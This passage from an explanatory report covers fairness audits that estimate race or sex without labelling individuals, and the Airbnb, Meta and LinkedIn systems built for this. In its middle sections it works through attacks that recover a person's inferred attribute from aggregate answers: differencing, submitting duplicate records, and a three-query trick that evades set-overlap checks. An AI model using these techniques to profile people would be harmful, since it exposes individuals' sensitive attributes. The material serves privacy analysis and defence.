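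The usual corrections are unreliable for search results because a search engine selects people or documents for relevance. Candidates returned for a nursing job, for example, may differ from typical members of their groups, so the classifier may make different errors on them. Jaenich and colleagues therefore run the same search on a separate pool of records whose groups are known, and use the top results from that pool to correct the estimates for the real search. The classifier needs training only once, and learning the correction for a new search takes less than two milliseconds.

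They tested this on 97 searches of 6.5 million Wikipedia articles, grouped by geographic location, gender and the age of the topic. Their fairness measure compared the mix of groups in the top 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 results with the mix among all relevant articles, giving more weight to the top of the list. The table shows the average error in that measure for a labelled pool of 10,000 articles. Lower is better, but the figures are not percentage points.

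| Method | Location | Gender | Age of topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 0.212 | 0.068 | 0.173 |
| Adjusted probabilistic count | 0.298 | 0.064 | 0.285 |
| KDEy | 0.132 | 0.037 | 0.129 |

KDEy reduced the raw count's error by a quarter to almost a half. The adjusted probabilistic count was worse than no correction for two of the three attributes. When the researchers reduced each attribute to two groups, the raw count was nearly as accurate as KDEy, and the differences were not statistically significant.

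Jaenich and colleagues chose Wikipedia over hiring data because the collection is large, public and labelled with several attributes. But in hiring data, unlike in Wikipedia, people choose whether to reveal their group, which affects who is in the labelled pool. The researchers acknowledge that they did not model this self-selection, and they leave confidence intervals to future work.

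## Whether quantification prevents individual inference

Fabris and colleagues favour quantification both for its accuracy and because, they argue, it lets an organisation measure fairness without gaining a tool for labelling people. But most of their methods rely on an underlying classifier, and they expected that some people would be tempted to use it on its own to label individuals. They cite the use of BISG in the Ally settlement as an example. They therefore tested whether a method could estimate a group's share well while labelling individuals badly.

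### The decoupling test

The test used the Adult dataset, where the hidden attribute is sex, and compared the raw count, the adjusted probabilistic count and SLD. For each method, the researchers measured the average error in the estimated share of men among the people the decision model approved or rejected. They also measured how well the scores behind each estimate labelled the same people individually at a 50% cut-off. They repeated both measurements while varying the prevalence in either the auxiliary set or the audited data.

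They used two measures of labelling. Accuracy is the share of people labelled correctly. F1 combines the share of flagged people who are members with the share of members flagged:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of members flagged, FP the number of non-members flagged and FN the number of members missed.

The adjusted probabilistic count estimated shares much better than the raw count and about as well as SLD, but it was no better at labelling individuals, and its labels were sometimes worse than random guesses. SLD improved both the estimates and the labels, though Fabris and colleagues call the improvement in labelling minor. When men became rare in the audited data, SLD labelled hardly anyone a man, so its F1 was low, but its estimate of men's share stayed accurate. The researchers concluded that "decoupling is possible", meaning that a method can estimate shares accurately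 without labelling individuals accurately.

The result for the adjusted probabilistic count was inevitable, because the method leaves the raw count's labels unchanged. The test shows that an auditor can improve a group estimate without improving the labels. But anyone who obtains the quantifier also obtains the classifier, and can label people just as well as they could without the correction. With SLD, the method that Fabris and colleagues recommend, they can label people slightly better.

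### Why the labels looked so poor

The labels were least reliable when the attribute's prevalence differed greatly between the auxiliary set and the audited data. Suppose men make up 90% of the auxiliary set but only 10% of the people being audited, and the classifier relies on a single clue that 80% of men and 20% of women show. It gives people with the clue a 97% probability of being a man and everyone else 69%. Both figures are above 50%, so it labels everyone a man and is correct for only 10% of them.

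The adjusted probabilistic count still gives the right total. The average predicted probability of being a man is 91.7% for men and 74.8% for women in the auxiliary set, and 76.5% overall in the audited data. The estimated share of men is therefore (76.5 − 74.8) / (91.7 − 74.8), or 10%. SLD also gives 10%, and lowers the individual probabilities to 31% and 3%. Because both are below 50%, it labels everyone a woman, with an accuracy of 90% and an F1 of zero.

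Someone looking for men could drop the 50% cut-off and flag only the people with the clue. In every 100 people, they would find 8 of the 10 men and wrongly flag 18 women. About 31% of the people they flagged would be men, three times the share in the audited data, and their labels would be right for 80% of people. The prevalence shift made the default cut-off useless, but the classifier still ranked people as well as before. The user could also tell from the quantifier's estimate of 10% that the original probabilities are far too high.

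Accuracy and F1 at a fixed cut-off are therefore weak tests of whether someone could misuse a model. AUC, which measures ranking, would have been more informative, and in this example it would not have changed with prevalence. The shift disappears if someone applies the classifier to people who resemble the auxiliary set, such as the company's ordinary customers.

### What a quantifier returns for one person

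A quantifier takes a set of records and returns an estimated prevalence. The definition allows a set of one person, so suppose the lender from the previous section applies its quantifier to one applicant at a time. Half of the people in the auxiliary set are members, and the underlying classifier gives members an average membership probability of 68% and non-members 32%. The table shows what each method returns for an applicant with a classifier probability of 60% and for one with 45%.

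| Method | Applicant with 60% | Applicant with 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 100% | 0% |
| Probabilistic count | 60% | 45% |
| Adjusted count | 100% | 0% |
| Adjusted probabilistic count | 78% | 36% |
| SLD | 100% | 0% |
| HDy | 100% | 0% |
| Copying the auxiliary set's share | 50% | 50% |

The probabilistic count averages the scores in a set, so for one person it returns that person's score. For a score of 60%, its adjusted version returns (0.60 − 0.32) / 0.36, or 78%, which anyone who knows the two constants can convert back to 60%. Scores above 68% or below 32% would give results above 100% or below 0%, which software normally trims to 100% or 0%. The adjusted count also falls outside that range for any single person, giving 133% for someone who is flagged and −33% for someone who is not.

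SLD takes several rounds to reach its answer. In a set of one, the estimated prevalence is simply that person's latest probability, so each round's correction builds on the last:

odds after *t* rounds = auxiliary odds × (person's odds / auxiliary odds)^*t*

With a score of 60% and an auxiliary prevalence of 50%, the ratio in brackets is 1.5. The estimate rises from 60% to 69%, 77% and 84%, and approaches 100%. With a score of 45%, the ratio is below 1, so the estimate falls towards zero.

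SLD moves a person's estimate to 100% if their score is above the prevalence in the auxiliary set, and to 0% if it is below. If members made up 30% of that set, someone with a 40% probability would also end up at 100%, because a score above 30% means that their data are more typical of members than of non-members. SLD therefore returns the label that best fits the person's data, regardless of how rare the group is. If the software stops after a fixed number of rounds, the result does not quite reach 0% or 100%, and an attacker can use the formula to recover the original score.

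When applied to a single applicant, HDy also returns a label. The applicant's score fills one bar of the histogram, and the best-fitting mixture consists entirely of whichever group has the larger share of its scores in that bar. The only method that reveals nothing about the applicant is copying the auxiliary set's share, which ignores the audited data.

### Differencing

An attacker can also learn a person's score from large sets by comparing an aggregate computed with that person and one computed without them, which is called differencing. Suppose the probabilistic count gives an average of 0.4503 for 1,000 people, and 0.45 for the same people without one of them. The attacker multiplies each average by the size of its set and subtracts:

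1,000 × 0.4503 − 999 × 0.45 = 450.3 − 449.55 = 0.75

The missing person's score is 0.75. Someone could make such an inference without intending an attack, for instance by comparing this week's figures with last week's after one customer has joined.

Rounding makes the attack less precise. If both averages are rounded to four decimal places, the score could be anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.85. With three decimal places, the possible error is about 1, as wide as the whole range of scores. But rounding to three decimal places gives little protection in small sets, and for sets of 10 and 9 people it would still reveal the score to within about 0.01.

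Differencing also avoids the trimming that hid extreme scores in sets of one. In the example, the adjusted probabilistic count gives about 36.19% with the person and 36.11% without, and neither estimate needs trimming. Multiplying each unrounded estimate by the size of its set and subtracting gives 1.194, and 0.36 × 1.194 + 0.32 is again 0.75. SLD's estimate is not a simple average, so subtraction does not recover the score exactly. But a person whose data look more typical of members raises the estimate more, so an attacker can add each person separately to the same set and rank them by how much the estimate rises.

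The attacker learns only what the classifier infers, which may be wrong. Employees who can run the classifier can get the same inferences directly, so these attacks matter most when outsiders can send data to a quantifier but cannot see the classifier.

### Minimum set sizes and query limits

An organisation could refuse to give an estimate for fewer than, say, 500 people. That would not prevent the example above, which used sets of 1,000 and 999. It may not even prevent estimates for one person, because the quantifier cannot check whether records describe different people. An attacker could submit 500 copies of one person's record, and the probabilistic count would return that person's score. The software could reject exact duplicates, but the attacker could then vary details that hardly affect the score.

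Another option is to check each request against earlier ones and refuse any set that differs from a previous set by only a few people. An attacker can avoid that rule with three requests. Let G and H be two separate groups of 500 people, and let T be the target. The attacker asks for the average of G plus T, then of H plus T, then of G and H together, and multiplies each by the number of people to get a total:

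total(G + T) + total(H + T) − total(G + H) = 2 × T's score

Every set contains at least 501 people, and any two sets differ by at least 501 people. To catch this, the organisation would have to check whether any combination of its answers isolates someone, including answers given to different users who might be working together.

A strict limit on requests is more practical for an audit, which needs only two estimates. If the organisation fixes the sets of approved and rejected people in advance and gives one estimate for each, outsiders cannot isolate one person by subtracting one estimate from another. This protection weakens if the organisation repeats the audit every month on nearly the same customers. The people who maintain the quantifier's software can also bypass a limit that the software enforces.

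### Deleting or avoiding the classifier

Deleting the classifier and its scores after the audit removes the immediate tool for inferring individuals' attributes. But keeping the auxiliary set is more dangerous than keeping the classifier. The set pairs people's data with their sensitive attributes, so someone could use it to train another classifier. It is also the most sensitive file in the procedure, because it records what its members said about themselves.

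Deleting both is safer but makes the next audit expensive. As Fabris and colleagues point out, the auditor must retrain the quantifiers whenever the decision model changes. Without the auxiliary set, each retraining would need a new survey, so a company that frequently updates its model has a strong reason to keep the survey answers.

An auditor could also use a quantifier with no underlying classifier, and so estimate the group's share of applicants without scoring anyone. Suppose 30% of a group's members live in a certain district, compared with 10% of non-members, and 14% of the lender's applicants live there. If members and non-members among the applicants live there at the same rates, the group's share of applicants is (14 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 20%.

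The same three figures give every applicant a probability of belonging to the group. By Bayes' theorem, it is 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.14, or 43%, for applicants from the district and 16% for those from elsewhere. More generally, a quantifier can estimate a group's share only if members' data differ from non-members' data, and anyone who knows the difference can use it to infer individuals' attributes. Leaving out the classifier adds a step for the attacker, which in this case is the calculation above.

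### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much an answer can depend on any one person, as Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*. An organisation achieves it by adding random noise. A procedure *A* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *S* and *S′* that differ in one person's data and any set of results *B*:

P(*A*(*S*) is in *B*) ≤ e^ε × P(*A*(*S′*) is in *B*)

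A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with one version of a person's data as with another. If an attacker knows everyone else's data and thinks there is a 50% chance that the target's record has some feature, the result cannot raise that probability above about 73%.

Replacing one of *N* people can change an average of scores between 0 and 1 by at most 1/*N*. The standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of √2/(*N*ε). With ε = 1, the standard deviation is 0.14 percentage points for 1,000 people and 2.8 points for 50.

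This noise defeats the attack in the differencing example. To recover the score, the attacker multiplies each noisy average by about 1,000, which also multiplies the noise. The result is 0.75 plus an error with a standard deviation of 2, so the attacker learns almost nothing about a score that must lie between 0 and 1.

The noise affects a fairness audit more than you would expect from these figures, because the audit's later calculations magnify it. In the previous section's example, the lender approved 400 of 1,000 applicants, and the adjusted probabilistic count gave a gap in approval rates of 31 points. With ε = 1 for each of the two estimates, the noise in that gap has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, small enough for the audit to remain useful. If the lender had only 50 applicants and approved 20 of them, the standard deviation would be about 25 points, almost as large as the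 gap.

Repeated answers also weaken the protection. If the lender gave 400 answers for each of the two sets in the differencing attack, with fresh noise every time, the attacker could average them to reduce the error from 2 to 0.1. To prevent this, an organisation sets a total ε and divides it among all its answers. With a total of 1 spread equally over 10 answers about the same people, the noise would be 1.4 points in each average for 1,000 people and 28 points in each average for 50 people.

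The people in the auxiliary set need separate protection, because a classifier trained on their answers may reveal those answers. Kalemaj and colleagues note that models are particularly likely to memorise labels, the answers they learn to predict. Label differential privacy protects only the labels and treats the rest of each record as known. In *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks*, Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2024) describe randomised response, a classic way to achieve this. It flips each yes-or-no answer with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 27% for ε = 1.

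An auditor can correct for the flips with the same formula as the adjusted count, treating the flipped answers as a classifier that correctly identifies 73% of members and wrongly flags 27% of others. The flips let each respondent plausibly deny their recorded answer, but they also make the estimate less precise. For a survey of 1,000 people in which 20% belong to the group, the standard error of the group's share rises from 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points.

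None of this noise stops someone who has a customer's data and a copy of the classifier from computing that customer's score, because they don't need to request an average. Fabris and colleagues say that decoupling should ideally come with privacy guarantees for individuals, but their experiments did not include any.

### Learning individual labels from group shares

An organisation that publishes only group shares may still help others infer individuals' attributes. BISG, for example, takes its probabilities entirely from published census tables. Researchers call the general technique learning from label proportions. The learner sees each person's data but knows only what share of each group, or "bag", has the attribute.

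Suppose an organisation publishes a religious minority's share of the population in two areas, and an advertiser knows which residents subscribe to a certain magazine. In the first area, 20% of residents subscribe and 22% belong to the minority. In the second, 60% subscribe and 46% belong. If the share of subscribers who belong is the same in both areas, and so is the share of non-subscribers who belong, the totals fit only if those shares are 70% and 10%. In the first area, 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10% is 22%. The advertiser can then assign each resident a probability of belonging to the minority without having seen anyone's religion.

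With more data, the advertiser would train a model. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe proportion matching, a method that chooses the model whose average prediction in each bag comes closest to the bag's known share. Under mild conditions and with enough randomly formed bags, this method finds the model that best predicts individuals.

The groups in published tables are rarely formed at random. Minority members in one area may be more likely to subscribe than those in another, which would make the inferred probabilities wrong. A model trained on neighbourhood tables may therefore be less accurate than one trained on individual answers, but it could still be accurate enough to sell adverts or single people out.

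Busa-Fekete and colleagues also measure how much a group share helps an attacker guess one person's label. They compare the attacker's best success rate with and without the released information, and call the difference the attack advantage. If the rest of a person's data reveal nothing about the attribute, the advantage is:

advantage = min(*p*, 1 − *p*) − average of min(*α*, 1 − *α*)

When half the population belongs to the group (prevalence *p* = 0.5), an attacker with no other information guesses a person's membership correctly 50% of the time. Knowing the exact share of members, *α*, in the target's random bag raises this to about 62% for bags of 10 people, 56% for bags of 50 and 51% for bags of 1,000. When 30% of the population belongs, knowing *α* for a bag of 50 gives almost no advantage, because the best guess is still "not a member" unless members happen to make up more than half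 of the bag.

Large groups therefore protect individuals well by this measure. But the measure assumes the attacker already knows how the attribute relates to people's other data, so it counts only what the release adds to that knowledge. If the advertiser already knew that 70% of subscribers belong to the minority, publishing the area totals would give it almost no advantage. The measure does not count the harm when the advertiser learns that pattern from the totals.

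Kalemaj and colleagues also hold that a privacy test must account separately for how well an attacker could do from general correlations alone. In their test, an attacker tries to distinguish people's true labels from plausible ones generated by another model. Because the generated labels follow the same general patterns, the attacker should do no better than a coin toss unless the model being tested has memorised particular answers. This is a sensible way to check whether a classifier exposes the people who answered a survey, but a classifier could pass and still predict everyone else's attributes accurately.

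Differential privacy has the same limit. Suppose each of the two areas has 1,000 residents and the organisation adds noise to both totals with ε = 1. The advertiser's 70% estimate for subscribers would typically change by only about 0.3 percentage points. A subscriber who had refused to take part in the survey would get nearly the same score, because the inference comes from a pattern in other people's data. Enough noise to hide that pattern would also hide the group differences that an auditor wants to measure.

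Exact group shares may be a poor compromise between privacy and usefulness, even when the aim is only to protect the people in the data. Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested them on benchmark and synthetic datasets against differentially private methods that add noise, such as randomised response. At all or most levels of privacy, the noisy methods gave models that were at least as accurate as those from exact shares.

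### How quantification can still lower the risk

In *Measuring Fairness under Unawareness via Quantification*, a 2023 extended abstract, Fabris and colleagues claim more modestly that decoupling "should help deter" people from using these models on individuals. An auditor who relies on raw counts can improve an estimate only by building a better classifier, whereas one who uses quantification can correct the total without changing the classifier. The organisation then has less reason to buy browsing histories or link customers to outside databases, either of which would also make its individual labels more accurate.

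A large organisation could go further and use a deliberately weak classifier. Suppose 20% of a population belongs to the group, and the classifier flags 55% of members and 45% of non-members. Only 23% of the people it flags are members, so it is almost useless for profiling. But if the auditor knew those error rates exactly and applied the adjusted count to a million people, the standard error of the group's estimated share would be only about half a percentage point.

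The weak classifier's error rates are hard to estimate accurately. If the auditor estimated them from an auxiliary set of 1,000 people, half of them members, the estimates would add an error of about 18 points, compared with 2.5 points for a classifier that catches 80% of members and wrongly flags 20% of others. Reducing the error from 18 points to 1 would take about 340,000 people whose attribute is known, so a company that did this would hold a very large store of sensitive data even though its classifier was weak.

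Not storing individual results has fewer drawbacks. A fairness audit, unlike the Ally payments, does not require a list of people sorted by probable race. If the software adds each person's score to a total and then discards the score, neither a hacker who steals the audit's results nor a marketing department that asks for them gets a list of names. Someone who wanted a list would have to run the classifier on the customer file again, which a company can prohibit and log.

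These precautions work best against leaks and casual reuse. They do much less to stop a company from profiling its own customers, because it already has their data and can train a new classifier whenever it finds enough people whose attribute is known.

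## Company systems that release only aggregates

Airbnb, Meta and LinkedIn have each built a system that estimates the race of people in the United States but releases only group figures. Between them, the companies use several of the precautions from the previous section, including deleting individual results, adding noise and restricting repeated measurements.

| | Airbnb's Project Lighthouse | Meta's Variance Reduction System | LinkedIn's PPRE |
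|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the attribute | An outside partner's judgement of a first name and photo | BISG, from surname and ZIP code | BISG, plus survey answers from about 6% of US members |
| Where individual values exist | With the partner's staff | Inside the tool that runs BISG on each batch of viewers | In the memory of the testing team's program |
| What the system releases | Booking success rates by group | Noisy counts of an advert's viewers by group | Average test results by group |
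| Main finding | The gap between Black and white guests fell from 2.7 to 1.4 points | Uneven delivery fell, but adverts cost more per person reached | No significant gaps in two ranking systems |
| What users must trust | The partner and one Airbnb team | Meta's control of a model that adjusts bids | LinkedIn's deletion and approval rules |

### How Airbnb uses names and photos

After Black travellers complained that hosts were turning them away, Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse in 2020 to compare how guests of different races fare on its platform. Hosts react to the race they think a guest is, so Airbnb measures perceived race rather than asking guests how they identify. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company does this without keeping a list of guests by race. The team rejected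 BISG, which had proved too inaccurate in preliminary internal research. They also ruled out software that judges race from faces, so people at an outside partner judge perceived race from each guest's first name and profile photo.

An Airbnb analyst first counts how many of each guest's booking requests hosts accepted and rejected. These counts could identify someone if, for example, only one guest had 11 acceptances and one rejection. Airbnb therefore makes the data *k*-anonymous by averaging similar counts and dropping unusual records, so that each guest's counts match those of at least *k* − 1 other guests.

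If everyone with the same counts also has the same race, anyone who knows a guest's counts can still work out the guest's race. A rule called *p*-sensitivity prevents this by requiring at least *p* different races in each set of matching records. If a set has fewer, Airbnb changes someone's recorded race at random. The table is based on an example from Basu and colleagues in which *k* and *p* are both 2.

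| Guest | Accepted, rejected | After k-anonymity | Partner's judgement | Race in the final table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1.5 | White | White |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 1.5 | White | Black |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | White | White |
| 4 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | Black | Black |
| 5 | 11, 1 | Removed | None | None |

The partner never receives the booking counts, and Airbnb is not supposed to learn which race the partner assigned to each guest. Airbnb replaces account numbers with random ones and encrypts the names and photos so that only the partner can read them. The partner returns a race for each random number. Airbnb's anti-discrimination team matches the races to the altered counts, applies p-sensitivity and removes the random numbers. It then deletes the files it exchanged with the partner, and it deletes the final table after 30 days.

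Basu and colleagues chose *k* = 5 and *p* = 2 after simulating the loss of accuracy. With *k* = 5, the smallest change that an experiment could reliably detect rose by up to 20%. In simulations with 400,000 booking requests, a true 1-point narrowing of the racial gap appeared on average as 0.97 points with *k* = 5 and 0.89 points with *k* = 100.

These rules stop an attacker from being certain of a guest's race, but the attacker may still make a good guess. If four of the five guests with the same counts have the label "Black", an employee who knows a particular guest is one of the five can be about 80% sure of that guest's label. Basu and colleagues leave such guesses to future work because their main aim is to stop attackers from identifying many people with certainty at once. They point out that someone who wanted to target only a few users could look at their photos.

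The partner may be the weakest point. Its staff see a face, a first name and a race together, so a dishonest employee could match the photos with others online. Basu and colleagues rated the likelihood of this attack as high and were studying ways to disguise faces. They thought an Airbnb insider was unlikely to alter the software to save the link between random numbers and accounts, but doing so would expose everyone in the dataset. Airbnb's *2024 update* (2024) promises not to associate perceived race "with specific people or accounts", but this covers only Airbnb's own analysis, because the partner has to attach a race to every name and photo it receives.

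### Airbnb's booking gap

Airbnb published its first results in 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that they came from a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests made in 2021. Guests perceived as Black booked successfully 91.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. By 2023 the rates had risen to 94.8% and 96.2%, according to Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024). The rate for Asian and Latino guests rose from 93.4% to almost 96%.

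The gap in booking failure rates between Black and white guests nearly halved from 2021 to 2023, from 2.7 to 1.4 percentage points. The relative difference shrank much less because failures became rarer for both groups. Black guests' attempts were 46% more likely to fail than white guests' in 2021 (8.6% against 5.9%) and 37% more likely in 2023 (5.2% against 3.8%).

Airbnb gives part of the credit to making more guests eligible for Instant Book, which lets them book without the host's approval, and to making pending requests more prominent so that hosts would answer them. Project Lighthouse had also shown that Black and Latino guests were less likely to have reviews, which help guests to book, so Airbnb made it easier for people to get reviews for trips that someone else had booked. The published figures do not separate the effects of these changes, but Airbnb could make all of them without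 knowing any guest's race.

In September 2026, Airbnb's website still presented the December 2024 report as its latest update, so the most recent public figures are for 2023.

### How Meta's estimates steer adverts

Meta uses its estimates both to measure and to change what people see. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued the company, alleging that its algorithms discriminated when choosing which Facebook users would receive housing adverts. The two sides announced a settlement the same day. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the highest penalty the law allowed. According to the Justice Department, Meta also withdrew an audience-finding tool and some targeting options from housing advertisers, and built the Variance Reduction System to reduce racial and other disparities in who sees their adverts.

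*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that compares the people who see an advert with everyone eligible to see it under the advertiser's targeting choices. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 40% of the showings, the "variance" is 10%, because 10% of the showings would have to move from men to women to match the eligible audience.

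To estimate race, the system collects the surname and ZIP code of each person who sees an advert. When it has enough viewers for a batch, a separate tool applies BISG and returns noisy totals for Black, Hispanic, white and other viewers. The system adds these totals to the advert's running count and clears the batch.

The errors build up because each batch gets its own noise. Suppose the noise typically changes a count by 5 in a batch of 100. After 100 batches, the total would typically be off by about 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. Adding the same amount of noise once, to the final total, would reduce the typical error to 0.05%.

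Adverts on Facebook and Instagram compete in an auction for each slot. Meta's system can raise or lower a housing advert's bid, which changes its chance of winning. The adjustment depends on which groups the advert has under-served so far and on a numerical summary of the user from a model trained on how people respond to adverts. Meta excludes race, and anything derived directly from it, from that summary.

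Timmaraju and colleagues say that this avoids using race directly at the individual level. But the model that adjusts bids has to learn something very close to a user's race. Suppose an advert has under-served only Black users. In training, each showing to a Black user counts as +1 and each showing to anyone else as −1, although the model receives only noisy totals for groups of showings. For a user with a probability *b* of being Black, the expected score is:

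*b* − (1 − *b*) = 2*b* − 1

This is positive when *b* is above 50%. A perfectly trained model would therefore favour a higher bid for users who were more likely than not to be Black. (A second model does the same for gender, and the system raises the bid only if both agree.)

The model thus learns about individuals from group totals, as the advertiser in the previous section did. Behaviour can be a strong clue to race, as the Facebook Likes experiment showed. Meta clears its BISG batches but keeps this model. Someone with access to it could try to identify Black users by specifying that only Black users were under-served, then listing the users whose bids the model would raise. The list would contain many errors if the model had learned poorly from the noisy totals.

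In a two-week test, the system cut the share of housing adverts with a racial variance above 10% by 54%, compared with adverts outside the system. It cut the equivalent share for gender by 76%. A version that could only raise bids cut these shares by 30% and 54%, respectively. These are relative reductions, so they do not show how many adverts still exceeded 10%. Meta has since applied the system to housing adverts for all its US users.

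*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested Meta's system with real adverts and found that it reduced variance but raised advertisers' cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The paper's own method reduced that cost and reached more people in every group.

The same researchers criticise the settlement's terms. Meta has to balance the number of showings rather than the number of people reached, so ten showings to one woman count as much as one showing each to ten women. Meta can reduce a disparity by showing an advert less often to the better-served group, without showing it to anyone else. Meta can also choose to apply the system only to small advertisers.

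In January 2023 Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets for the system, with court oversight through 27 June 2026. They also chose the consultancy Guidehouse as an outside reviewer, according to Marketing Dive. Unless the court extended its oversight, it has now ended, and users depend more on Meta's own rules for the estimates and the model.

### LinkedIn's two teams

LinkedIn wants to check whether the AI that recommends jobs, ranks posts and helps recruiters find candidates treats members of different races equally well. Only about 6% of its US members have stated their race in a voluntary survey, and they are not representative of the rest. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's solution, Privacy-Preserving Probabilistic Race/Ethnicity Estimation (PPRE), which combines the survey with BISG estimates.

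LinkedIn had also considered correcting statistically for who answered the survey, which showed which group was worse off but gave unreliable estimates of the gap's size. According to an earlier paper on PPRE, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024), the company considered estimating race from members' stated affiliations too. It rejected this because it did not want to infer and assign a race to any member, and because affiliations are an unreliable guide to race.

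Osoba and colleagues set out four principles for the system:

- Data minimisation: use as little personal data as possible.
- No individual assignment: never give a member a single race.
- Strong security: prevent unauthorised access, and prevent anyone from linking estimates back to identifiable people.
- No persistent associations: avoid any lasting record that ties members to a race.

The last principle ruled out even an encrypted table of deliberately falsified survey answers.

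PPRE divides the data between two teams within LinkedIn. The testing team, which works on responsible AI, has each member's ID and six race probabilities. The product team has each member's ID and the results of the AI system under test, such as how well it ranked jobs for that member. The teams use secure two-party computation, which lets two parties calculate something from their combined data without revealing that data to each other.

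To match their records, the teams encrypt members' IDs with a method that gives the same result whichever team goes first. Raising a number to a power has this property. If the teams' secret keys are 3 and 5, an ID of 2 becomes 2³ = 8 and then 8⁵ = 32,768. In the other order, it becomes 2⁵ = 32 and then 32³ = 32,768. The real system uses enormous keys and a kind of arithmetic that is very hard to reverse. The calculation then takes six steps:

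1. The testing team encrypts its IDs and probabilities, sends them to the product team and deletes its readable copy.
2. The product team encrypts those IDs again, shuffles the rows and sends them back.
3. The product team encrypts its own IDs and test results and sends them to the testing team.
4. The testing team encrypts those IDs again, matches the two tables and deletes the IDs.
5. The testing team decrypts the probabilities and uses them to calculate encrypted totals for each race, without decrypting the test results.
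6. The product team decrypts the totals and works out each group's average.

Step 5 relies on additive homomorphic encryption, which lets someone add encrypted numbers together, or multiply them by known numbers, without decrypting them. Suppose three members have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3 of being Black, and the product team's encrypted scores for them are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5. The testing team calculates:

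0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.72

The result stays encrypted. The probabilities add up to 1.2, so the weighted average for Black members is 0.72 / 1.2 = 0.6. This kind of encryption does not allow division, so the product team has to divide the totals after decryption. To hide the estimated size of the group, the testing team first multiplies both totals by a random number, say 7. The product team then receives 5.04 and 8.4, and 5.04 / 8.4 is still 0.6.

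The calculation is practical for very large datasets. The version that Badrinarayanan and colleagues tested could process two tables of 20 million rows each in under an hour. But Osoba and colleagues estimate that testing and debugging the software cost at least ten times as much as for a comparable system run by one team.

### Flipped answers and capped probabilities

Someone who compared the outputs of many tests might still learn how a member had answered the survey. To reduce this risk, the testing team applies randomised response before using the answers. With *k* possible answers and a privacy parameter ε, the probability of keeping the true answer is:

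P(keep) = e^ε / (e^ε + *k* − 1)

With LinkedIn's six racial categories and ε = 2, about 60% of true answers would stay unchanged, and each of the rest would be replaced with one of the other five categories. But LinkedIn uses ε = 4.5, which leaves about 95% of answers unchanged.

If 12% of respondents are Black and someone manages to read a record marked "Black", that label would be right about half the time with ε = 2 but 92% of the time with ε = 4.5. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that 4.5 is high for a standalone privacy guarantee, and they also rely on the system's other protections.

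Random flipping also distorts the figures for small groups. If 1% of respondents are Native American, about 2% of records will be labeled Native American after flipping, and slightly more than half of those labels will be wrong. Badrinarayanan and colleagues left a correction for this to future work.

The testing team also caps near-certain probabilities. When a member's highest probability is above 82.5%, the team lowers it to a small random amount below that level and spreads the difference over the other races. Survey answers would otherwise stand out because they put 100% on one race, but the cap makes them resemble the most confident 10% or so of BISG estimates. If 6% of the people in a test had answered the survey, about 40% of the capped records would be theirs.

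The cap hides where an estimate came from better than it hides what the estimate indicates about a person. Anyone who knows the procedure can tell that a probability just below 82.5% may have been much higher before the cap.

Capping also makes gaps look smaller. Suppose two groups of equal size have success rates of 70% and 60%, and the testing team knows everyone's race but caps its certainty at 80%. The weighted averages become 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 60% = 68% and 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 60% = 62%, so a gap of 10 points looks like 6.

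### Results for two ranking systems

Before testing its products, LinkedIn checked that the encrypted calculations gave the right answers. The researchers created 40,000 ranked lists with known differences between neighbouring positions and ran them through the whole system. It recovered every difference to within 0.0003; for example, it measured a difference of 0.1200 as 0.1202. The check did not test the race estimates, because the simulated members had random race probabilities.

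The researchers checked those BISG estimates against the survey answers. Adding first names barely helped. Using first names and surnames without location slightly improved the overall fit but gave worse estimates for smaller groups, so LinkedIn kept ordinary BISG. Survey respondents differ from other members, so this check cannot show how accurate the estimates are for everyone else.

PPRE also gave plausible results in a trial on job seniority. It estimated that 23.3% of white members and 21.9% of Black members held senior roles, while an analysis that used only survey answers had found 34.6% and 33.4%. The gap between the groups was similar in both analyses, but the levels were very different. Osoba and colleagues attribute the difference in levels to differences between survey respondents and US members in general.

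The first product test compared members in neighbouring positions in lists ranked by an AI system. If members of one group were regularly more relevant than the people ranked just above them, the system would be placing that group too low. To have enough pairs to compare, the researchers combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and everyone else into another. They found no significant sign of unfair ranking in the top six positions. The test could have missed a problem affecting only one of the groups they combined.

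The other test measured how close a system's lists of recommended items for members came to the best possible order. The researchers kept all six racial categories separate and again found no significant differences. But every group scored below 80% of the average for the full test population, which would be impossible if the six groups made up that population. The race test probably covered only part of it, since LinkedIn excludes members outside the United States, because BISG does not apply to them, and residents of some states, because of local privacy laws.

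In the second test, "no significant differences" means that the confidence intervals for all six groups overlapped. This is a lenient rule for comparing any two groups. For two independent averages with the same margin of error, the 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the averages is up to 40% larger than an ordinary significance test requires. Some leniency is reasonable with 15 pairs of groups, since a few pairs may differ by chance. But the intervals also don't account for errors in the BISG estimates.

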